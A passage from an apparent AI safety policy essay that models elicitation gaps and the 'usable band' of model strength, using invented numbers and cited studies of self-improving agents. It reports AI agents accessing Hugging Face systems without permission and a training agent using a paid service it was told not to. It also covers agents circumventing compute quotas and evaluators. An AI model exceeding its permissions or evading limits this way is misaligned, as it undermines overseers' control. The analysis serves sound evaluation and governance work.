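Working as a group seems to have helped. The web version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that removing the shared forum lowered the result for flattery from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison rests on a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. In an earlier project on a different problem, training a model without fully reliable labels, Anthropic ran nine agents for a combined 800 hours. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000.

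These agents improved other models' behaviour and did not raise their own abilities. One part of the study came closer to self-elicitation, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. An agent can therefore make useful changes to a model stronger than itself, at least when an automated audit can measure the result. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could raise a stronger model's dangerous skills in the same way.

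### Effort that grows with the model

An outside attacker brings about the same money and skill to a weak model as to a strong one, but a deployed agent's elicitation effort depends on how strong the model is. A stronger model can write better tools, learn more from its logs and manage more copies of itself. An agent below some level of strength may gain nothing from trying to improve itself.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) showed an early sign of such a starting point. In its experiment, language models rewrote a program that used them to improve other programs. GPT-4 produced better versions within a few rounds, but only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 achieved an improvement of at least 3%.

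*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup closer to ordinary deployment, in which an agent started with only a command line and could write its own tools during a task. On 50 software problems, the ability to make tools raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate from 62% to 76% and GPT-5's from 60% to 68%. GPT-5-Mini's rate fell from 60% to 58%. The weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, dropped from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

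More recently, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern. Four models rewrote a 49-line scaffold while using it, and nobody else analysed their failures. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had each gained about five percentage points on new tasks of the same kinds. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than two, which could be chance, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower than when it started.

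A simple model captures this pattern. It has four quantities, all but a on the same scale of capability:

- s is the model's strength as its evaluators measure it, with their usual scaffold and budget.
- s0 is the strength at which a model begins to gain from working on itself.
- a is the extra capability that self-elicitation adds for each unit of strength above s0.
- D is the danger level for the route to harm in question.

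For a model at or above s0, self-elicitation adds a(s − s0). This is the elicitation gap between the deployed agent and the evaluators. The model reaches the upper edge of the usable band when its total capability equals the danger level:

s + a(s − s0) = D

s(1 + a) = D + a·s0

s = (D + a·s0)/(1 + a)

With the invented values D = 10, a = 0.5 and s0 = 6.4, the upper edge is (10 + 3.2)/1.5 = 8.8. A model that its evaluators rate at 8.8 can add 0.5 × (8.8 − 6.4) = 1.2 by its own efforts, which brings it to 10.

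Because the gap grows, a safety margin that was right for one model will be too small for a stronger one. Suppose a developer studies a model of strength 7 and correctly finds that self-elicitation adds 0.3. If it keeps that margin for later models, it will approve any model up to strength 9.7. But a model of strength 9.7 would add 1.65 through self-elicitation and reach 11.35, well past the danger level of 10.

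The result also depends on a, which nobody has measured for research-capable AI. With a = 0.25 the edge would be about 9.3, and with a = 1 it would be 8.2. If s0 is below D, the edge stays above s0 however large a is, because a model weaker than s0 gains nothing from working on itself. Measuring s0 may therefore be more useful than measuring a. A developer could look for s0 in weak models, where the test is safer.

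### Whether the gains level off

Some evidence is against the formula's assumption that gains keep growing in a straight line. Xia and colleagues also ran four models on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, where making tools added 3.2 percentage points for GPT-5-Mini, 3.4 for GPT-5, 4.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four. In the smaller sample, each problem counted for two percentage points, so much of the apparent growth may have been noise. The full test did not include GPT-5-Nano, so it doesn't change the evidence for a starting point.

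Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated two skills that self-elicitation combines, writing improvements to a scaffold and using them. They found almost no relation between a model's strength and its skill at writing improvements. On one test, updates written by a 9-billion-parameter model raised scores by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for updates written by Claude Opus 4.6.

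Mid-range models benefited most. On software problems, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, against 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Opus 4.6. Qwen3-32B often failed to load the new instructions, or loaded them and then stopped following them. Lin and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 gained little because it already solved most of the problems.

However, a model that has little room to improve on a test may still be able to improve on harder tasks. Xu deliberately chose tests that were far from solved, and the stronger model in each family gained more on them. Xu's agents could also rewrite the whole scaffold, while Lin and colleagues allowed changes only to instructions, stored skills and memories. Xu's conditions seem more relevant because dangerous research tasks are presumably among the hardest a model can attempt, although four models are too few to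 establish how gains vary with model strength.

If gains from self-elicitation level off, the upper edge changes only if the limit is smaller than the gain the model needs to reach the danger level. In the example above, the model needs to add 1.2 points to reach the danger level of 10. A limit of 2 points would therefore leave the edge at 8.8, while a limit of 0.8 would raise it to 9.2 (10 − 0.8).

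Evaluators can also shrink the gap by using better scaffolds. Xu's three successful models wrote scaffolds that performed about as well as Codex and Claude Code, products that engineers had built for the purpose. An evaluator who started from one of these products would have found almost no gap. For today's scaffolds, the value of a may therefore be close to zero when evaluators are well equipped and large when they test with a bare command line. This is less reassuring about fine-tuning and large numbers of copies, because a better scaffold in a short test reproduces neither.

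### What compute quotas can limit

A developer controls much of what a deployed agent can use. It can cap the agent's tokens, forbid new copies, keep it away from idle chips and refuse it access to any model's weights. Such limits would rule out a two-week search for a better scaffold or a ten-hour training run. They are also easier to check than an agent's abilities, which makes this the most practical of the objections. If the developer enforces a quota, its evaluators can test the model with the same quota instead of assuming unlimited resources.

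Quotas do little to prevent cheap improvements. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet made its own tools, the average cost per software problem rose only from $0.56 to $0.68. Time quotas may also restrict some agents more than others. In tests by Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving its trained models after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still making progress after ten.

Improvements also accumulate, because a limit on each task doesn't prevent an agent from saving a tool and reusing it in the next hundred tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used none of its own resources to build the scaffold that raised its score to 59.5%. To keep deployment under the same conditions as the test, a developer would have to delete such tools regularly or include them in the next evaluation.

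The agent must also be unable to get around the quota. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test gained access to computing systems at Hugging Face without their evaluators' permission. For a model that can do this, the relevant budget includes the resources it could obtain as well as those it is permitted to use.

Finally, quotas restrict useful work. Chen and colleagues' agents depended on parallel copies, shared notes and repeated training runs, which a cautious developer would forbid. A strict quota could make a model safe enough to use but much less useful.

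### An ability that the agent never uses

A developer might accept all this and still argue that a model shouldn't count as dangerous for something it could do for itself but never does. Many agents have permission to write tools but rarely do, and most of those that Rank and colleagues tested stopped well before their ten hours were up.

This objection confuses capability, which is what the agent would achieve if it tried, with inclination, which is whether it would try. Both affect the risk, but a developer learns about capability by getting the agent to do its best, and about inclination by watching what it does in many ordinary situations. A developer who rates a model as weak because it didn't try is treating a lack of inclination as a lack of capability.

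The distinction between skills and propensities isn't always sharp, and Redwood Research admits it doesn't know how to separate them precisely. Redwood's working definition ties capability to a particular deployment, so a developer could leave out self-elicitation if it could prove that the agent would never improve itself in that deployment. This would be hard to prove, because an agent's inclinations can change much more easily than its abilities.

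Sometimes a short reminder is enough to make an agent's tool-making useful. Xia and colleagues first told their agent at the start of each task that it could make tools, and it solved 64% of the 50 problems, compared with 62% when it made no tools. When they added a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help, it solved 76%. The model and its permissions were the same both times. A developer who had seen only the first version would have concluded that this agent gained almost nothing from making tools.

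An agent's inclination can also change during a single task. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had access to a paid OpenAI service for scoring the model it was training, and was told not to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it could not use the service to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it used the service to do so. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. A test that ended after three hours would have missed the violation.

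The defence that a model "never uses" an ability is weak for research-capable AI, because the developer wants the ability used. Redwood Research makes a similar point about models that deliberately hold back. If a model hid its research ability in general, many engineers would be working to make it better at research. Those engineers would also turn an agent's occasional tool-making into a habit, because making tools helps it get more done.

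Inclination does matter at a later step. A developer may have good evidence that its model would build a better search tool but wouldn't use it to attack someone, and it can use that evidence to argue that a model above the danger level is still safe to deploy under certain conditions. But it should measure the capability first and argue about inclination separately. With the values used earlier, a model of strength 9 that never works on itself can still reach 10.3. If the developer records it as a 9, nobody will think to reassess it when a user adds a reminder to the prompt.

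## How each choice moves the upper edge: a worked example

The 9 and the 10.3 in that example need a unit before anyone can use such numbers to compare a self-eliciting agent with evaluators or thieves. The same unit has to measure how strong a model is, how much elicitation strengthens it, and how strong it must be to become useful or dangerous. Test scores won't work as that unit, because a gain of five percentage points may be large on one test and trivial on another.

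### Effective training compute as the unit

A common choice is effective training compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines growth in it as the increase in raw computation that would give the same performance without algorithmic innovation. The ninefold "effective scaleup" in Anthropic's example of a normal year is growth of this kind.

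Each point on the scale is a tenfold increase in effective training compute, so a model of strength 9 has ten times as much as a model of strength 8. The zero point is arbitrary. According to the same source, effective compute from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training at the time, was growing more than tenfold a year. At that pace, models gain one point in a little less than a year.

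Elicitation fits on this scale too. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or putting solved examples in its prompt. They converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain" in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
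2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to do equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The gain is g = log10(C′/C). In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second copy, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. With this technique, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had no judge. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so g was at least 1.4. Training the judge took about 0.05% as much compute as training the original model.

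Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would (0.7 points), and some more than a twentyfold increase would (1.3 points). The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe models from the GPT-3 and early GPT-4 period. Developers have since built some of the techniques into their models, so an evaluator who tells a current model to reason step by step probably gains little. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own and often had only two models to compare.

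### Newer measurements

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same unit to models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve of test scores against training compute for OpenAI's GPT series. It used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1, the reasoning model probably built from it, on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, or one point.

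For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from reasoning training and half from letting the model think for longer. The two gains multiply, so if the total is one point, each is worth about 0.5. Developers now usually include reasoning training when they make a model, so of the two, an evaluator or attacker can still vary only the thinking time.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two models on the same science questions. The model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match what the other did with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. At that rate, an attacker could gain 0.4 points on the developer by letting the model think for about three times as many tokens. The rate can't hold indefinitely, since MIRI also found that extra tokens stop helping a given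 model beyond some number.

The smallest gain comes from the measurement closest to research, in *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. In October, a scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 think harder let it get 1.38 times as much from a research project's compute as the same model did at its maximum reasoning setting, and cost 53% more. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Because the figure is a multiplier on research compute, it can't go straight onto a scale of training compute, but it suggests that extra thinking adds little once a tester starts from the maximum setting.

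Most recent studies report percentage points instead. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute raised token budgets far above the usual ones. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points across six models on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. Going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. Converting such results would require a curve of scores against training compute for comparable models, but Epoch AI had to leave out Google's Gemini family because it lacked compute estimates.

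Gaps between scaffolds vary just as much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 (excluding runs spoiled by a software fault) and by 6 points for GPT-5.5. The simplest scaffold had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of these gaps. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference between those two commercial products and METR's own general scaffolds, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The elicitation gap between a competent evaluator and someone with a polished product can therefore be close to zero.

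*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls for better ways to measure all such gains. Until those methods exist, any worked example, including the one below, has to use invented numbers.

### The width of the band

Let s be a model's strength with a plain, standard scaffold. Let U be the elicited capability at which the model becomes useful for alignment research, and D the danger level for one route to harm. The developer's effort adds g(dev) to s, and the reference actor's adds g(ref).

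The model is useful when s + g(dev) ≥ U, which puts the lower edge at U − g(dev). It is too dangerous when s + g(ref) ≥ D, which puts the upper edge at D − g(ref). The width of the usable band is the difference:

width = [D − g(ref)] − [U − g(dev)]

width = (D − U) − [g(ref) − g(dev)]

D − U is the distance between the useful and dangerous levels, and it would be the band's whole width if everyone were equally good at elicitation. The other bracket is the elicitation gap, which is how much better the reference actor is at elicitation than the developer. Each tenth of a point in that gap narrows the band by the same amount. When the gap reaches D − U, the band closes, because any model strong enough to be useful to the developer is already too dangerous in the reference actor's hands.

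Under the formula, a developer can also widen the band without weakening any attacker. If its engineers find a way to get 0.2 points more alignment research out of a model, the lower edge falls by 0.2 and a weaker, safer model is enough. This works only while the method stays inside the company and helps with research more than with harm. If the company publishes a general-purpose scaffold, g(ref) rises as well and the width stays the same.

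### The candidates compared

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 10, U is 8.5 and the developer's full effort adds 0.5. The lower edge is then 8.0, whoever the reference actor is, and the distance from useful to dangerous is 1.5.

| Reference actor | Gain at the upper edge | Upper edge | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators before a release | 0.3 | 9.7 | 1.7 (apparent) |
| The developer at full effort | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
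| An outside attacker with the weights | 0.9 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| A self-eliciting agent | 1.2 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| An attacker running a self-eliciting agent | 1.8 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

The width of 1.7 is misleading because it assumes more elicitation effort when measuring usefulness than when measuring danger. A company that used its evaluators' effort as the standard would approve a model of strength 9.6, because the evaluators can raise it only to 9.9. The company's engineers could then raise the same model to 10.1.

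By the earlier formula, a self-eliciting agent adds half a point for every point of strength above 6.4, which gives the edge of 8.8. If an attacker steals such an agent and their gains add fully, the edge comes from

s + 0.9 + 0.5(s − 6.4) = 10

1.5s = 12.3

s = 8.2

At that strength, the attacker adds 0.9 and the agent adds another 0.9. Either alone would close at most about half of the band, but together they close almost all of it.

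The widths are easier to judge when converted to time. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer would pass through a band of 1.5 points in 18 months and one of 0.2 points in about ten weeks. In Anthropic's example of progress at double the normal rate, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, or 1.9 points, so the wider band would last about nine months and the narrower one less than six weeks. Ten weeks is hardly enough to train a model, test it and organise a research programme around it, so a developer that took the last row seriously would have to plan to stop in the band rather than pass through it.

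In the row for the self-eliciting agent, the agent's tool-making counts toward danger but not toward usefulness, as if the developer had forbidden it and the agent had found a way round the ban. A developer might reject that assumption. If the developer allows tool-making, alignment research gains too. With the agent's own gain in place of the developer's 0.5, the lower edge solves s + 0.5(s − 6.4) = 8.5, which gives 7.8, and the band widens from 0.8 to 1.0. It doesn't return to 1.5 because a gain that grows with strength is larger at the upper edge than at the lower one, and so lowers the upper edge more. In the notation of the earlier formula, the width is (D − U)/(1 + a).

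### A band that moves

Better elicitation methods that everyone can use shift the whole band toward weaker models without changing its width. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that such methods increased efficiency by a further factor of three each year, or about 0.5 points. That estimate is several years old, and nobody knows whether the rate still holds.

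If it did, a year of progress would move the attacker's band in the table from 8.0–9.1 to 7.5–8.6. A developer who hasn't yet trained a model would benefit, since a weaker one would now be useful. But a developer whose model of strength 9.0 was acceptable last year would be worse off. If someone has stolen the weights since then, they could now bring that model to 10.4 instead of 9.9.

A safety margin is meant to cover both this drift and the gap on the day of the test. METR (2024) describes an evaluation protocol that adds such a margin for later work by the developer and by outsiders, particularly after a theft. In the example, evaluators who add 0.3 need a margin of 0.6 to allow for an attacker who adds 0.9 today, and 1.1 to allow for a further year of new methods. In this unit, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's original policy is about 0.8 points, which would cover the attacker at the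 time of testing but not a year later. It would also fall slightly short of the 0.9 that the self-eliciting agent requires at its edge.

### When the danger level differs

The example so far uses the same danger level for every actor. That is reasonable for an attack on software, where a given amount of skill does similar damage whoever directs it. Automated AI research is different because a thief may lack the chips to turn a model's ideas into better AI.

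Suppose that, for this reason, a stolen model becomes dangerous in AI research only at 10.6, while the developer, with its own data centres, still reaches the danger level at 10. The thief's upper edge is then 10.6 − 0.9 = 9.7, and the developer's is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The developer's own use of the model therefore becomes dangerous first, even though the thief gets more out of it.

The actor with the lowest D − g among those who might use the model therefore sets the threshold. This need not be the strongest elicitor, because a higher danger level can outweigh a larger gain. The thief would set the threshold for AI research only if the thief's danger level were below 10.4. A thief with a few more chips might have a danger level that low, and a state with large data centres almost certainly would. For hacking, where the danger level is 10 for everyone, the same thief's edge remains 9.1.

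Chips that the thief uses to fine-tune the model or run it for longer affect the thief's gain, g, while chips needed for experiments and for training a successor affect the danger level, D. An analyst who uses the same shortage both to lower g and to raise D will make the thief look much less dangerous than is justified.

### Several abilities on one scale

The model in this example represents strength as a single quantity, but elicitation rarely improves everything at once. Davidson and colleagues surveyed several techniques, including Toolformer, which trained a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests, this helped more than a twentyfold increase in compute would have, but it didn't improve translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. A follow-up study, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, listed its reliance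 on an ill-defined "average task" as one of its serious limitations and recommended measuring dangerous abilities directly.

General strength also does not predict some skills that matter for elicitation. *R^3-Bench* (2026) tests how well models divide a limited budget among several problems, which an agent running many copies of itself would have to do. It compared the results with an index that combines more than fifty benchmarks. Pairs of models within three points of each other on the index differed by 9.6 to 21 percentage points in how far they fell short of the ideal division. Pairs more than four points apart differed by 12 to 19.2 percentage points, so the gap between two models on the index gave no useful information about the gap in this skill.

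Most importantly for the band, a gap can open even when the developer and the attacker work equally hard. U concerns alignment research and D may concern hacking, so g(dev) and g(ref) may measure gains in different abilities. If the same month of work adds 0.9 points to a model's hacking and 0.5 to its research, the band's width falls to 1.1, as it does with a stronger attacker.

Some evidence suggests that hacking performance improves with more elicitation effort. In the hacking competitions that McFadyen and colleagues used, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a test of medical advice, which a second model graded against doctors' criteria, larger budgets barely raised scores. Ease of checking can't fully explain this difference, because computers check SWE-Bench Pro automatically and scores on it barely improved either. None of these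 tests measures alignment research, so the size of this second kind of gap is unknown.

The unit doesn't work for some tasks. A language model without a scaffold can't run code or keep files, however much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ would match what an agent does. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another in such cases, which is why s in the example includes a standard scaffold. The unit is also hard to interpret where extra training barely helps. For one mathematics test, their fitted curve equated fine-tuning plus a vote among many answers with 1.2 million times the training compute, or about 6 points. They considered some of their estimates from this method implausible. A gain that large reflects how slowly the comparison models improve with training more than how much the techniques help.

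### Gains that overlap or grow

The edge of 8.2 for an attacker with a self-eliciting agent depends on the attacker's gains and the agent's gains adding fully, but they probably overlap. If the attacker builds a search tool that the agent would have built anyway, the second tool adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when people combine techniques for the same task, though they had too little data to test this. In one project they reviewed, researchers added six techniques in turn to a model that solves programming problems. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly.

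If half of the attacker's 0.9 duplicates the agent's own work, the upper edge is 8.5 and the band is 0.5 wide. If all of it does, the edge returns to the agent's 8.8. At a tenfold increase a year, the band could therefore last from ten weeks to almost ten months, depending on the overlap.

Gains can also reinforce each other. Goemans and colleagues argue that complex systems, such as groups of agents with many tools, can produce increasing returns when the underlying model is highly capable. If an attacker's fine-tuning made an agent better at improving itself, the edge could be lower than 8.2.

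The same technique may be worth more on one model than on another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain from training methods as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. If the same holds for elicitation, the upper edge depends on the gain at that edge for every actor, not just the self-eliciting agent. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against this. A developer shouldn't assume that the gap will close by itself as models improve.

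### Uncertainty about the gap

Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100 times is 2 points wide on this scale, more than the 1.5 points between useful and dangerous in the example. Part of the range reflects real differences between tests and models, but a developer with only such estimates couldn't tell whether the band was wide or closed.

Setting the upper edge by the attacker's average gain can still let a dangerous model through. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.9 or 1.5. The average is 0.9, so the developer sets the edge at 9.1 and approves a model of strength 9.0. One time in three, the attacker can bring that model to 10.5, above the danger level of 10. To stay below that level in all three cases, the developer would have to set the edge at 8.5, which leaves a band of 0.5. Uncertainty about the gain narrows the band just as a stronger attacker does, so measuring the gain better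 can widen the band without any change to the model or its security.

A company may be unable to remove some of the uncertainty, because it can't test its model with a foreign state's secret data. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for improvements that depend on things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data or undisclosed software flaws. They note that in past research, specialised data have matched a thousandfold increase in training compute. That is 3 points, twice what it would take to close the band. The figure comes from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, who warn that their highest estimates may reflect weak comparisons.

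Without a good estimate, evaluators can make the test easier for the attacking side. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's red team gets extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. For example, the team might know exactly how the safeguards work or face weakened versions of them. Those tests concern safeguards, but evaluators could do something similar for capability by giving the model hints or counting a task as solved at a low success rate. This advantage would stand in for the missing part of g(ref), but its size remains a judgement until someone measures how many points a hint is worth.

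## One standard for all dangers, or one for each route to harm

Even a developer that knew exactly what each actor could get out of its model would still need a rule for choosing among the resulting upper edges. In the worked example these ran from 9.7 for the company's evaluators down to 8.2 for an attacker running a self-eliciting agent, and the band began at 8.0. There are four main candidates for the rule:

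- The strongest-actor rule assumes the most capable plausible actor for every danger.
- The matching rule picks the relevant actors for each route to harm and lets the lowest resulting edge bind.
- The weighting rule counts each actor according to how likely it is to get the model.
- The fixed-effort rule gives every model the same reproducible test and compares the scores.

### Assuming the strongest actor

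The argument for the strongest-actor rule is that nobody can reliably predict who will end up with a model, and that approving a dangerous model is much worse than holding back a safe one. The argument also assumes that one actor is the most dangerous on every route to harm. Painter comes close to endorsing the rule for AI systems that can improve AI, because he wants companies that have them to prepare for the most serious threats. None of the company frameworks compared earlier applies the rule to all dangers.

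The assumption of a single most dangerous actor is doubtful. An intelligence service with stolen weights may be the best at hacking, while the developer, with its data centres, may be the first to reach the danger level in automated research. Also, if the rule sets the edge at 8.2 whether or not the attacker can get the model, better security never allows the developer to use a stronger model.

A defender could reply that the strongest actor is only a starting assumption, which the developer may replace once it shows that this actor can't get the model. That sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it turns the rule into a strict version of matching.

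### Matching the actor to the route

Under the matching rule, the upper edge is the lowest value of D − g across all routes to harm and the actors relevant to each. If the edge is 9.1 for hacking by a thief, 9.5 for the company's own automated research and 8.8 for harmful action by the agent itself, the model's upper edge is 8.8. Using this rule means assuming that the developer can list the routes and actors, and that one unacceptable route makes a model unacceptable however safe it is otherwise.

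The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) supports matching elicitation effort to each route to harm, since it ties elicitation to the misuse actors in each risk scenario. Microsoft's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, similarly scales elicitation resources to those of the actors in each threat model.

An obvious weakness of this approach is that whoever writes the list controls the result. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect catastrophes from these. A route that isn't on the list can't determine the danger threshold. Companies still choose the actors, but the AI Office limits their control over the list by naming four risks that every signatory must consider: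 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

A list of actors can also miss combinations. Assessing the thief and the self-eliciting agent separately gives an edge of 8.8, but a thief who runs the agent lowers it to 8.2, so the developer has to list that pair as a separate actor.

### Weighting by likelihood

The weighting rule assumes that someone can estimate each actor's chance of getting the model and compare the harms that would follow. No framework discussed so far uses the rule to decide how much elicitation to assume. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the nearest wording, a Google DeepMind threshold for weapons that refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale".

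Weighting has to apply to harm, not to elicitation gains, because a threshold based on the average gain can let through a model that the strongest attacker could make dangerous. If a thief has a 10% chance of getting the model and then a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the risk from theft is 0.5%, and the developer has to say whether it accepts that risk.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and a company could choose ones that suit it. If the true chance of theft were 40%, the risk would be 2%. But the matching rule relies on probabilities too. Someone who leaves a state off the list because security would "probably" stop it has applied an unstated cutoff. Critics can at least dispute a stated number, so weighting may be most useful for deciding which actors belong on the list.

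### Giving every model the same test

The fixed-effort rule works only if one model is already known to be safe and models rank in the same order on the test as they would in an attacker's hands. The AI Office's provision for "similarly safe or safer" models is similar. It lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher than a safe reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no other reason to expect more risk.

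Testing every model with the same prompts and settings can mislead evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, recommends in its *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators that answers always be scored in the same way. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. For instance, a new model might score 58 and the reference model 60 with a standard scaffold, but 80 and 65 with the best scaffold for each.

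Defenders of fixed effort can treat the test as a screen. The AI Office requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, and evaluators can use their best methods to produce a second score for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

### One model under three conditions of use

Take a model of strength 8.4 and a danger level of 10. A person adds h points through their own elicitation, and the agent adds a points for each point of strength above 6.4. The upper edge is then

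s = (10 − h + 6.4a)/(1 + a)

All the values in the table are invented.

| Conditions of use | Actor who sets the edge | h | a | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company, agent under a compute quota | Malicious employee running the agent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.9 |
| Inside the company, no quota | The same employee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer whose harmful copy passes the developer's checks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
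| Published weights, on release | Any attacker who downloads them | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Published weights, a year later | The same, with a year of new methods | 1.4 | 0.5 | 7.9 |

The model has the same weights in every row, but it is acceptable inside the company, even without a quota, and too dangerous to offer for fine-tuning or to publish.

If security keeps all outsiders away from the weights, the remaining threats are the agent and the company's staff. The AI Office counts AI models as well as people among possible insider threats, and even good security may not stop a determined employee. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, discusses an earlier security goal that some colleagues read as covering technically sophisticated staff with authorised access to the weights. He thinks stopping such staff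 from stealing the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. In the example, a quota that halves the agent's gain raises the edge from 8.5 to 8.9.

The risk from a fine-tuning service depends on whether the developer's checks work. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose testing a model both with and without its safeguards. If the model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, they think a company may be able to offer it through an ordinary interface with restrictions, but should develop highly reliable safeguards before offering fine-tuning.

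Google's published danger tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model without restrictions on the training data. Customers therefore already had more ability to elicit dangerous behavior than the tests accounted for.

The number of customers also matters. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous copy that passes the checks, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. The matching rule gives the same edge for ten customers as for 10,000, but the weighting rule accounts for the number of customers.

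Once the weights are public, the strongest-actor and matching rules agree for hacking, because the strongest attacker can download the model too. The weighting rule sets every actor's chance of access at 100%, so the only chance left to weigh is that someone uses the model to do harm. People also keep developing new elicitation methods. If these add half a point a year, even a model of strength 8.0, the weakest one useful to the developer, would reach the danger level about seven months after release.

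The AI Office's security duties end when the weights become public, which makes sense because nothing is left to steal. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one public model, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead. But a model that looks less capable with a standard scaffold can turn out stronger with a better scaffold, so this exemption also depends on elicitation.

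The fixed-effort rule gives the same score under all these conditions because the model is the same. The rule can't determine where a developer may use the model unless someone adds an assumption about access.

### Whether a worst-case standard rules out alignment research

Critics of worst-case standards worry that they would exclude the models that alignment research needs. If the standard for every route to harm were an attacker running a self-eliciting agent, the band in the example would run only from 8.0 to 8.2. Critics of mild standards worry that they would allow dangerous models. A developer that used its evaluators' edge of 9.7 would approve publishing the model of strength 8.4, along with much stronger ones.

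Part of this dispute comes from applying one standard to every use of a model. Alignment researchers need to be able to run the model, but they don't need the company to publish it or sell fine-tuning access to it. A developer can assume a very capable attacker when deciding whether to publish a model and still use that model internally. But outside researchers would then lose access, which would concentrate alignment work in companies that also profit from their models.

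Restricting access doesn't always help. Suppose a model has to be half a point stronger than assumed to be useful, which moves the lower edge to 8.5. The internal band then closes unless there is a quota, which keeps it about 0.4 points wide, provided the quota doesn't make the model less useful. If the band closes even with a quota, the developer has to wait for better safeguards or go ahead with a model that fails the developer's own standard.

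### The cost of waiting

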